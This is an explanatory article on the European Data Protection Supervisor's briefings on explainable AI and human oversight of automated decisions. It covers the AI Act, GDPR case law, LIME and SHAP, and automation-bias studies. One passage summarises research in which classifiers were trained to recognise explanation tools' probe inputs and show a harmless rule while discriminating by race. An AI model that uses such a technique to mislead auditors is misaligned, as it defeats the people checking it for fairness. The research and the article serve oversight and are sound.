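# The European Data Protection Supervisor on explainable AI and human oversight: the TechDispatch briefings and the IPEN network

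## The EDPS, its TechDispatch briefings and the IPEN network

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent data protection authority for the European Union's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies (the "EU institutions"). It supervises the European Commission, the police agency Europol, the border agency Frontex and the other EU institutions, a role equivalent to that of the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, against companies and national governments. The office dates from 2004, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski has led it since December 2019.

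The EDPS also publishes short technology briefings called TechDispatch. Two of them concern computer systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview. The issue of 16 November 2023 covers explainable AI, or whether anyone can give understandable reasons for such a system's output. The issue of 23 September 2025 covers human oversight, or whether a person watching the system can catch and correct its bad decisions. Before each issue, the EDPS held a public event on the same subject through its Internet Privacy Engineering Network (IPEN), which brings together engineers, researchers and regulators.

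### One office, two laws

The EDPS's older job is based on Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 (EUDPR), which binds EU institutions much as the GDPR binds most other organisations. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPS can use the regulation to reprimand an institution, order it to honour people's requests about their data, ban a processing operation, impose fines or refer a case to the Court of Justice of the EU. It also comments on draft laws and answered 145 consultation requests in 2025.

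The EDPS's newer job comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. As market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law, it polices the AI systems that EU institutions put into service or use. As notified body, it also tests, certifies and inspects certain "high-risk" systems against the Act's requirements.

Data protection law applies whenever someone processes personal data, with or without AI, while the AI Act applies to the AI system itself, roughly as safety law applies to a lift. If an EU agency used a tool to rank job applicants, the EDPS would ask under the EUDPR whether the agency has a lawful basis for using the applicants' data and treats them fairly. Under the AI Act, it would ask whether the system has proper risk management, was trained on suitable data and can be overruled by staff.

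The annual report describes a "functional separation" between the data protection work and the AI Act work, which a new AI Unit is setting up so that complaints and enforcement follow clear procedures. However, this does not separate certification from market surveillance. If the EDPS certifies a system and later has to investigate it, it will be reviewing its own earlier judgement.

In 2025 the EDPS also surveyed which AI systems the EU institutions have. Most institutions relied on off-the-shelf tools rather than developing their own, and the systems with the greatest potential effect on individuals were more likely to appear in migration, law enforcement and employment. This matters for both briefings because an institution that buys a finished product can train its staff and give them authority, but probably has little say in how the vendor built the explanations or the override button.

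### What a TechDispatch is

Each TechDispatch describes one technology, gives what the EDPS's *TechDispatch* page calls a preliminary assessment of its possible effects on privacy and data protection, and lists further reading. The series belongs to the office's Technology and Privacy Unit, which tracks new technology and audits IT systems. A separate unit handles supervision and enforcement.

A TechDispatch has no legal force. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), on human oversight, states that it does not interpret the law. An institution cannot breach a TechDispatch or cite one as proof of compliance.

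By contrast, a formal EDPS decision binds the institution concerned, which can challenge it in court. Guidance falls somewhere between the two. It creates no new duties but explains how the supervisor understands existing ones, and an institution that ignores it should expect questions. TechSonar, a yearly foresight report, is the furthest from the law. According to the EDPS's *TechSonar* page, the report aims to anticipate trends, while TechDispatch provides in-depth analysis. The 2025–2026 edition covers six trends, including AI agents, AI companions and automated exam monitoring. A newer edition, which the EDPS was promoting in November 2026, includes AI-based employee monitoring.

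Still, a paper without legal force can have practical influence when the regulator publishes it. In May 2026, the EDPS (2026) issued a checklist on human intervention that refers readers to the 2025 briefing for an analysis of common misconceptions. In the week before that briefing came out, the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of more than 130 data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI, which the EDPS co-sponsored.

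Other issues of TechDispatch have also covered AI. In 2021 the EDPS examined facial emotion recognition, software that finds a face in an image or video, detects its expression and assigns an emotional state to it. The EDPS questioned whether such inferences are accurate at all, given how much expressions vary from person to person. It also raised concerns about fairness and transparency, since people may not know that software is analysing their emotions through a camera.

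The June 2025 issue covered federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data from many devices or organisations without collecting the data in one place. Each participant trains the model locally and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Hospitals can use this method to build a joint model without pooling patient records, although the changes they send can still leak information about those records. An issue on neurodata, meaning data about brain activity, came out in June 2024, and one on digital identity wallets came out in December 2025. As of May 2026, the EDPS had listed no new issue for that year.

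### IPEN

The EDPS launched IPEN in 2014 with national data protection authorities, academics and engineers. The EDPS press release *Engineering privacy* (2014), about the first workshop in Berlin that September, traces the idea to the mass surveillance revelations of 2013. The revelations had started a debate among internet engineers about their responsibility for users' privacy. Regulators had become better at stating what the law required of a new technology, but they had little direct contact with the people writing the software.

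The founders gave the network three tasks: to share information about privacy projects, to identify use cases where engineers could build privacy in at the design stage, and to start projects that produce reusable tools. The EDPS's *IPEN* page describes a core group that gathers information and organises events, and a repository of resources open to all participants. There is no formal barrier to joining. The Technology and Privacy Unit, which produces TechDispatch, also runs the EDPS mailing list for IPEN, so the briefings and the events come from the same office.

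IPEN's *Events* list records later workshops in Leuven, Frankfurt, Vienna, Barcelona and Rome. AI was already on the agenda in Barcelona in June 2018, three weeks after the GDPR took effect. According to an EDPS newsletter item reposted by Wired-Gov, the organisers asked participants whether privacy engineering could help solve the ethical problems of AI, and whether "data protection by design" could grow into "human rights by design". One suggestion was a Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment, which would extend the privacy impact assessment to other harms. The later events on explanation and oversight were also about more than privacy, since both topics concern whether a decision is right as well as who may see the data.

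In recent years IPEN's activity has mostly consisted of one or two events a year, on subjects such as synthetic data and central bank digital currencies. The 2025 event took place at Goethe University Frankfurt on 21 October, with 175 participants in person and online. It covered secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. The EDPS calendar lists no IPEN event for 2026, but it also omits the Frankfurt event, so this is weak evidence that none took place.

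### The two AI events

The event on explainable AI took place on 31 May 2023, in person and online, with the French research institute Inria as partner. Leonardo Cervera Navas, then the EDPS's director, chaired it and wrote about it in an EDPS blog post, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence needs Human Intelligence*. The event covered basic questions about what explainable AI is, how it works in practice, what its benefits and risks are, and how it relates to data protection.

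The discussion of risks is the most useful part of his account. Some participants warned that an explanation can be convincing rather than informative, and that its meaning varies with context and culture. Panellists added that explanations might expose trade secrets or help people game a system by revealing its logic. Cervera Navas also notes that an explanation can reveal personal information, which is awkward for a data protection authority because reducing opacity can then create a privacy problem. He wanted evaluation to focus more on people than on technology. His post does not attribute the individual points to speakers or cite studies for them, so it is better evidence of what worried those present than of how often these problems occur.

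The human oversight event, held on 3 September 2024 at Karlstad University in Sweden, is much better documented. The EDPS's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* page gives the whole programme. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who studies government use of algorithms, gave a keynote on what people expect of human oversight and what it really is. Claes Granmar, a specialist in EU law at Stockholm University, and Ben Wagner of TU Delft then discussed the GDPR and the AI Act. Sarah Sterz of Saarland University and Leila Methnani of Umeå University covered the main challenges to effective oversight. In the last panel, Simone Fischer-Hübner of Karlstad, Jahna Otterbacher of the Open University of Cyprus and Johann Laux of Oxford discussed how to create better conditions for it.

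The EDPS set out its doubts about human oversight on the event page before the talks began. The page quotes Green's argument that oversight policies shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to the human operator, the person who monitors the system and can override it. It cites the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as cases where operators with inaccurate information made things worse. It also mentions reports of Tesla cars handing control back to the driver seconds before impact.

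Several of the questions for the panels follow from this. An operator who accepts a wrong suggestion from the system will be blamed for not understanding its limits, and one who rejects a correct suggestion will look even worse, having ignored a clear signal. Other questions were more practical, such as how to measure the effect of oversight if it is supposed to reduce risk, what skills an operator needs, and where to draw the line when oversight is slow and expensive. The bluntest question was whether laws requiring oversight could pave the way for defective systems, presumably because a vendor can always blame the human who was meant to catch the errors.

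### From the events to the briefings

The explainability briefing came out five and a half months after its event and repeats several of the concerns raised there in May 2023. The oversight briefing came out just over a year after its event in Karlstad and relies on work by Green, Wagner, Sterz, Methnani and Laux, who all spoke there. Sterz's contribution is the easiest to trace, because the EDPS's *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a set of slides for a Council of Europe network on technology in the courts, presents the briefing's definition of human oversight and cites a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues directly beneath it.

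This is a good way of working because the EDPS could question the researchers in public before relying on their papers, and the briefing drew on research that gives weight to the failures of oversight.

But the overlap also means that the event and the briefing are not independent sources. When they agree, it is partly because the same people supplied material for both. All eight invited speakers at Karlstad worked at universities. The programme included no vendor, nobody from an agency that runs such systems, no operator who supervises one for a living and nobody who had been subject to an automated decision. An experienced caseworker might have said which overrides are realistic on a busy day, or described a set-up where oversight works well. The keynote and the background page both started from scepticism, which made it harder for evidence of oversight working well to be included.

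### The legal rules and their dates

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The right would offer little protection if a decision no longer counted as "solely" automated once a person had glanced at the screen and clicked "approve".

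Article 24 of the EUDPR repeats the rule for the general work of EU institutions. Article 77 sets a stricter rule for operational data, such as the case files of the judicial cooperation agency Eurojust. It prohibits solely automated decisions unless EU law authorises them with adequate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention, as Wiewiórowski and an EDPS legal officer explained in an essay for Eurojust (2022).

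Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other information contradicts it. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act exempts police, migration, border and asylum work where the check is disproportionate under the law. The EDPS slides reproduce that exemption and add "[???!!!]" after it. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems have the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

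The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed them that summer by amending the Act through a "digital omnibus", a bill meant to simplify several digital rules at once. Parliament approved the AI part in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. According to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the new Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moves the duties for the eight listed areas of high-risk use, such as employment and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems, chiefly AI inside regulated products, have until August 2028. The human oversight requirement for the eight areas is delayed but otherwise unchanged. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk list, so it probably has little practical effect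 before December 2027 either.

Some of the Act already applies, including its bans on certain practices (since February 2025) and the Article 50 duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (since 2 August 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the reform more cosmetic than real and argues that it mostly gave the EU more time. That description fits oversight, because the delay resolves none of the difficulties from the Karlstad programme.

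The June votes did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission had proposed changes to that article separately in November 2025, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The rules on human intervention that already bind EU institutions when they automate decisions about people are therefore Articles 24 and 77 of the EUDPR, which the EDPS enforces in its older role.

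## Explainability: what the EDPS means by it and what explanations can show

People need to know why a computer system made a decision before they can overrule or contest it. For many AI models, this is hard to find out. A neural network turns inputs into an output through millions or billions of numerical settings. Its developers can read every setting, but no single one corresponds to a reason that a caseworker or a job applicant would recognise. Engineers call such a model a "black box".

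The EDPS's *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), the earlier of the two briefings, addresses this problem. It defines explainable AI as the ability of an AI system to give clear and understandable explanations for its actions and decisions. To get such explanations, a developer can either use a self-interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, or keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method works out afterwards which inputs seem to have mattered.

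Vítor Bernardo, who contributed to the briefing, gave a talk on the subject two weeks after it came out. In *Explainable artificial intelligence*, Bernardo (2023) used a decision tree as his example of a self-interpretable model. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether an applicant has a degree, so anyone can trace the path that led to a rejection. His example of a post-hoc method was LIME, and he headed the next slide "not a silver bullet".

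Explainability helps data protection because an organisation can judge a system's risks only if it knows how the system behaves. Cervera Navas made this point in the EDPS blog post on the May 2023 event and added that explanations are not enough if only a few experts can follow them.

Researchers have since taken up his warning that explanations can reveal personal data. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable* (2025), adding explanations to a system can conflict with its privacy requirements because attackers can exploit the explanations. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, by Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, compares how much sensitive data attackers could extract through different post-hoc explanation methods. Even without an attack, an agency that explains a rejection by showing the applicant a similar past case discloses part of someone else's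 file.

### The guidance of November 2025

Two years later, the EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for staff of EU institutions who buy, develop or run AI systems, devoted a chapter to interpretability and explainability. The chapter heading calls them a "sine qua non", an indispensable condition. The EDPS considers both prerequisites for complying with the EUDPR when an AI system processes personal data.

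The guidance defines interpretability as how well a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Explainability is the ability to give clear reasons for a particular output, even if the model remains opaque. The EDPS associates interpretability mainly with experts and explainability with end users, who need something simpler and more intuitive.

The guidance treats transparency separately, as the institution's duty to give meaningful information to the people whose data it processes. An institution could understand its system perfectly and still break this duty by telling applicants nothing. Bernardo used the term more broadly in slides that began with why transparency matters in AI, presented explainable AI as a response, and ended with questions for assessing transparency.

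The narrower meaning is an improvement, because engineers often call a model "transparent" when they can follow its workings, even though that doesn't help an applicant. But the EDPS doesn't quite keep to this meaning, and writes one paragraph later that an interpretable model "operates transparently". According to lecture slides from the ML Winter School Umeå, researchers also can't seem to agree on the difference between explainability and interpretability.

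To deal with an uninterpretable or unexplainable system, the EDPS proposes three measures:

- Documentation of the type of model and why the developers chose it, where the training data came from and why they suit the task, how accurate the system is for different groups, its potential biases, and its limitations.
- Considering explanation techniques such as LIME or SHAP.
- Analysing the system's outputs statistically and explaining the rationale of the results, or the lack of one.

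These measures are modest for something the EDPS calls indispensable. They do not include choosing an interpretable model, although the documentation must at least justify the choice of model. The EDPS also lists the stages at which the risk arises, from selecting a product to re-evaluating it, but omits the inception stage, when by its own account a developer selects the model architecture. An institution that builds its own system could therefore settle on a black box before it starts thinking about explanation.

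### A model that anyone can check

The guidance illustrates interpretability with a formula for house prices:

Price = 100,000 + (50 × square metres) + (10,000 × rooms) + (30,000 × postcode score)

For a home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postcode score of 2, the formula gives 100,000 + 4,000 + 30,000 + 60,000 = 194,000. To explain why the price is this high, one needs something to compare it with. A reference home of 100 square metres with two rooms and a score of 1 comes to 155,000, and the difference of 39,000 splits up exactly:

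| | Reference home | Home being priced | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 m² | 80 m² | −1,000 |
| Rooms | 2 | 3 | +10,000 |
| Postcode score | 1 | 2 | +30,000 |
| Total | 155,000 | 194,000 | +39,000 |

Anyone who reads the formula can also see that it is strange, because an extra room adds as much to the price as 200 square metres of floor space. An estate agent would object immediately, without any explanation software. The main advantage of an interpretable model is that people can find mistakes in its rules before they turn up in individual cases.

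Dalhousie University's *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of lecture notes, describes a similar, well-known medical case in which an interpretable model of pneumonia risk made a history of asthma appear to lower the risk. Patients with asthma in the data had usually gone straight to intensive care, so the model reflected the effect of better treatment. Because the asthma term was visible, the developers could remove it or ask a person to correct it, though the notes add that somebody has to notice the problem first.

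### How LIME and SHAP treat a black box

Even if nobody can read the formula, software can still feed homes into the model and record the prices it returns. LIME and SHAP both work using only these inputs and outputs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output at a time. It generates many variations of the 80-square-metre home by changing its features slightly, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For an image, LIME blanks out patches instead and produces a heatmap of the patches that changed the output most.

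The simple formula can be wrong about the model even close to the home in question. If the model added 40,000 to the price of any home of at least 75 square metres and otherwise ignored size, LIME would fit a slope through this jump, implying that each extra square metre adds value. But extending the home from 80 to 90 square metres would not change the model's price. The result also depends on how widely the user chooses to sample around the original, and two runs with different random variations can give different explanations.

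SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a reference output. The software switches the features one by one from their reference values to their actual values and records how much the output changes at each step. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. The order makes no difference with the house-price formula, so SHAP produces the same split as the table.

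The order starts to matter when features interact. Suppose the model also adds a bonus of 20,000 for homes with at least three rooms and a postcode score of at least 2. The home now costs 214,000. If the software switches the rooms first, the bonus appears only when the postcode changes, so it counts towards the postcode. In the reverse order, it counts towards the rooms. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives each feature half the bonus, and reports +20,000 for the third room. That figure is a fair average, but it doesn't show the owner that losing the room would lower the price by 30,000, or that the same room would have added only 10,000 in a cheaper postcode.

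The result also depends on the choice of reference. If the reference were a home in a district with a score of 3, the same postcode would count as −30,000 instead of +30,000. The number of combinations to test grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with 30, so the software usually has to take shortcuts for larger models.

A vendor could even exploit these methods to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records. The two methods generate artificial variations that look slightly different from real data, so the researchers trained the system to recognise them and apply a harmless rule instead. The explanations then often showed the harmless rule. Most vendors presumably don't do this, but a SHAP chart that shows no discrimination doesn't prove to a supervisor that a system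 is fair.

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for more than the EDPS does here. Under the checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, an organisation has to confirm that it prioritised a tool that closely approximates the system's logic. It should also have included interaction effects, and counterfactual tools that show what would have changed the result. The EDPS only tells institutions to consider LIME or SHAP, and sets no test of whether the explanation matches the model.

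### Is a black box necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded from problems like these that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equally good model and could replace the original. If it does not match in every case, it is wrong about some, and the person affected cannot know whether theirs is one of them.

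Rudin disputes the usual reply that black boxes are more accurate. She calls it a myth that AI must lose accuracy to be understandable. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Cervera Navas, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that it is difficult to make AI understandable to everyone without compromising predictive accuracy.

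Later work mostly supports her, at least for some kinds of data. INSEAD Knowledge describes a large-scale comparison, done with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, that often found no trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) still treats the trade-off as a central theme of the field but says it depends heavily on context. The case for simple models is probably strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as income, qualifications or years of service, and weaker for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own.

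Many decisions about people in public administration are of the first kind. Before accepting a complex model, an EU institution could reasonably ask the vendor to show how much accuracy a simple one would lose. It should also check that the simple model is simple enough to interpret. People can follow only about seven rules at once, according to the same INSEAD article, so a decision tree with 400 branches is too complex for people to follow.

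### Whether explanations help the person in charge

Even an accurate explanation is useful for oversight only if it helps the operator catch errors. In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS lists several flawed assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve it. The EDPS argues that explanations tend to cover routine decisions and may not reveal when a system cannot handle an unusual case reliably. They can also make a flawed model look legitimate. The briefing still recommends that systems give operators a clear rationale for each decision so that they can evaluate the logic.

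The warning comes from an experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Some cases came with a machine-learning recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and with different kinds of explanation. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of experts. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily interpreted explanation, the clinicians did significantly worse than without any help. This is awkward for the 2025 guidance, in which the EDPS asks for simple and intuitive explanations.

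Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The similar accuracy is important because if the AI were much better than the person, anything that made people agree with it more often would look like an improvement. The AI's help improved results, but explanations added no further improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

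Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. The researchers reasoned that people will check the AI if checking takes little enough effort or brings enough benefit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify. Difficult explanations helped less, and a larger financial reward for correct answers made people more careful.

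More recent evidence on language models fits this account. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies they could spot.

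The EDPS is right to reject the general claim, but it bases this on one experiment and says little about when explanations do work. They seem to help when the operator can check them against something other than the system. "The file contains no payslip for March" is useful because a caseworker can open the file and look. A chart showing that the postcode contributed 0.3 to a risk score gives the caseworker nothing to check. The heatmap in the guidance's own example, a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, is somewhere in between. It shows a radiologist where to look again, but not what the model found there. In the guidance, published seven weeks after its own warning, the EDPS writes that such a heatmap helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning, but it cites no study for this.

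All these experiments used artificial cases or tasks, and only the one by Jacobs and colleagues tested professionals in their own field. Caseworkers who use the same system every day might learn when to distrust it, or might stop reading the explanations.

### Large language models

No large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is currently self-interpretable. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that these models are too complex for anyone to trace the path from input to output. That leaves post-hoc methods, which give only approximations that are not guaranteed to be accurate or consistent. A language model can also explain its own answer, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so a plausible reason may not be the one that determined the answer.

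An EU institution that uses such a model therefore cannot fully explain how the model reaches its answers. The EDPS does not read the "sine qua non" so strictly as to rule out language models for every task involving personal data. It accepts that, for complex models, explaining individual outputs may be more practical than understanding the whole model. For decisions about people, the institution then has to rely on explanations of individual outputs, which are the less reliable kind.

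### What the law requires an explanation to contain

The EU Court of Justice set a standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not pay. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this conclusion, under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

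The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the home in the guidance's example, such an explanation might be that the price would have been 164,000 with a postcode score of 1.

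SHAP does not answer this question. In the version with the bonus, SHAP attributes 20,000 to the third room, although the price would be 30,000 lower without it. An organisation that gave the SHAP figure as the room's effect in a letter to the owner would be giving false information. To answer the Court's question, it should change the input, run the model again and report the new result. The words "actually applied" are also a problem for post-hoc methods in general, because an approximation may describe principles that the model did not apply. The judgment does not settle how close an approximation has to be.

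Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that these do not automatically justify a refusal. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access case by case. The judgment concerns the GDPR, but Article 17 of the EUDPR gives people the same right against EU institutions, where the authority would be the EDPS, and the two laws are meant to be interpreted alike. An institution that buys a scoring system therefore needs a contract that obliges the vendor to disclose how the system works, or it may have nothing to give the applicant or the supervisor.

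## Human oversight: its definition and the twelve assumptions the EDPS rejects

Even with a good explanation, somebody has to notice when a decision is wrong and be able to stop it. In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The system can be anything from a neural network to a short list of fixed rules.

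The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, after the system has produced an output but before it takes effect, because a person can still prevent harm at that point. For example, a caseworker might check a benefit refusal before the letter goes out. The EDPS also recommends audits, but an auditor's review of last year's refusals would not count as real-time oversight.

### Good oversight and good results

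The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of the system's decisions rather than being a formality. It calls oversight "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. In practice the two are hard to tell apart.

Both definitions depend on results, so oversight that fails cannot count as meaningful, however carefully the organisation set it up. A deployer can't know in advance whether its oversight is meaningful, because it would have to compare decisions made with and without the operator. If a caseworker reads 200 files properly and agrees with the system every time because it was right every time, she has improved nothing, so her work was not meaningful in this sense. The EDPS adds that the person should be "empowered and positioned" to monitor the system, but it doesn't explain whether oversight by an empowered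 person who makes no difference is meaningful.

Under the guidelines that EU data protection authorities apply to Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A witness before Canadian MPs, quoted on openparliament.ca, said that meaningful intervention requires enough time, training and support. An institution can check all these conditions before it switches the system on.

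The caseworker with the 200 files would pass the legal test. A well-trained reviewer with full authority would also pass, even if their overrides made the decisions worse. That would count as a failure only under the EDPS's definition. An institution would do well to use the legal test when designing the oversight and the EDPS's definition when checking whether it works.

### The twelve assumptions

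The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong or too optimistic, and illustrates each with an example.

| Group | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Systems will operate within predetermined conditions | Tesla on Autopilot that failed to detect a white truck, 2016 |
| Technology | Systems will hand over to a human in unusual situations | Babylon Health's symptom checker |
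| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | Mammography experiment, 2023 |
| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a human supervises | Durham police's HART tool |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | UK exam grades, 2020 |
| Interaction | Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX |
| Interaction | Operators have appropriate means to override | Polish profiling of unemployed people |
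| Interaction | Transparency and explainable AI improve oversight | Antidepressant experiment, 2021 |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | IBM Watson for Oncology |
| Human behaviour | Operators know what to do | Basque risk tool for partner violence |
| Human behaviour | Operators are able to do the task | Fatal Uber self-driving crash, 2018 |
| Human behaviour | Operators have "fitting intentions" | Australia's Robodebt |

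This list is somewhat inconsistent with the EDPS's own definition of an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. The EDPS warns deployers not to assume that operators have either, and by its definition some of the people in its examples were not operators.

### Whether automation sways judgement

The EDPS cites an experiment in the journal *Radiology* as its evidence that automation influences judgement. The EDPS's footnote attributes the experiment to Yala, Lehman, Schapiro and Barzilay, but the article number belongs to *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues.

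Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes and experience in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging.

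| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The EDPS correctly concludes that radiologists are susceptible regardless of experience, but when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group still got more than twice as many ratings right as the inexperienced group. Experience made an even bigger difference in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Both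 studies had only a handful of experts, so it is hard to say how much protection experience gives.

The drop in the mammography experiment is probably larger than it would be in a hospital. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than work with and without AI, so the drop includes whatever help the right suggestions gave.

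A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham has since made the missing comparison, using a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The final test set had 60 cases, and the AI was wrong on almost half of them. Where the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But where it flagged something harmless, the share of cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can check a spot the AI has marked, but they have no reason to look again for a cancer it missed.

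Some of this may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Who decides when a person follows a score

The EDPS argues that a decision is effectively automated when the person taking the final step accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, England, used from 2016 to forecast whether people they had arrested would reoffend.

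HART sorted people into three groups, as Urwin (2016) explains in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. "High risk" meant a predicted serious offence within two years, "moderate risk" a less serious one, and "low risk" none. People in the moderate group were eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution. The developers considered a serious offender labelled "low risk" the worst mistake, so they made HART more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. An officer who accepted every "high risk" label would therefore have kept some people off the programme unnecessarily.

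The EDPS writes that officers frequently followed HART's recommendation, and supports this with a quotation it attributes to Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019). The article is about automation bias in general and contains neither the quotation nor any mention of HART or Durham.

The published data suggest that officers didn't defer much to HART. They had to record their own forecast whenever they used the tool, and *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) found that the officers' forecasts matched HART's only 55.5% of the time. Two of the paper's authors had worked on HART, so they were not neutral, but such a low agreement rate does not make the tool look good. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that the forecasts were about equally accurate, at 53.8% for HART and 52.2% for the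 officers.

However, these figures concern forecasts, not charging decisions. An officer could disagree with HART and still follow it to be safe. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* adds that the force had not released data on how many people it charged or diverted after an assessment. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how often officers followed the tool, so the EDPS's claim remains unproven.

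The EDPS links the HART case to "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). The EDPS uses it for any human decision influenced by a system's recommendation, which would include a doctor who considers every suggestion carefully and rejects half of them. Wagner uses it more narrowly, for cases where a person acts as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system. One of his examples is police searches of air passengers whom an algorithm has picked out. He cites a Frontex estimate that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller. His main concern is that such token approval takes the decision outside the rules for purely automated ones.

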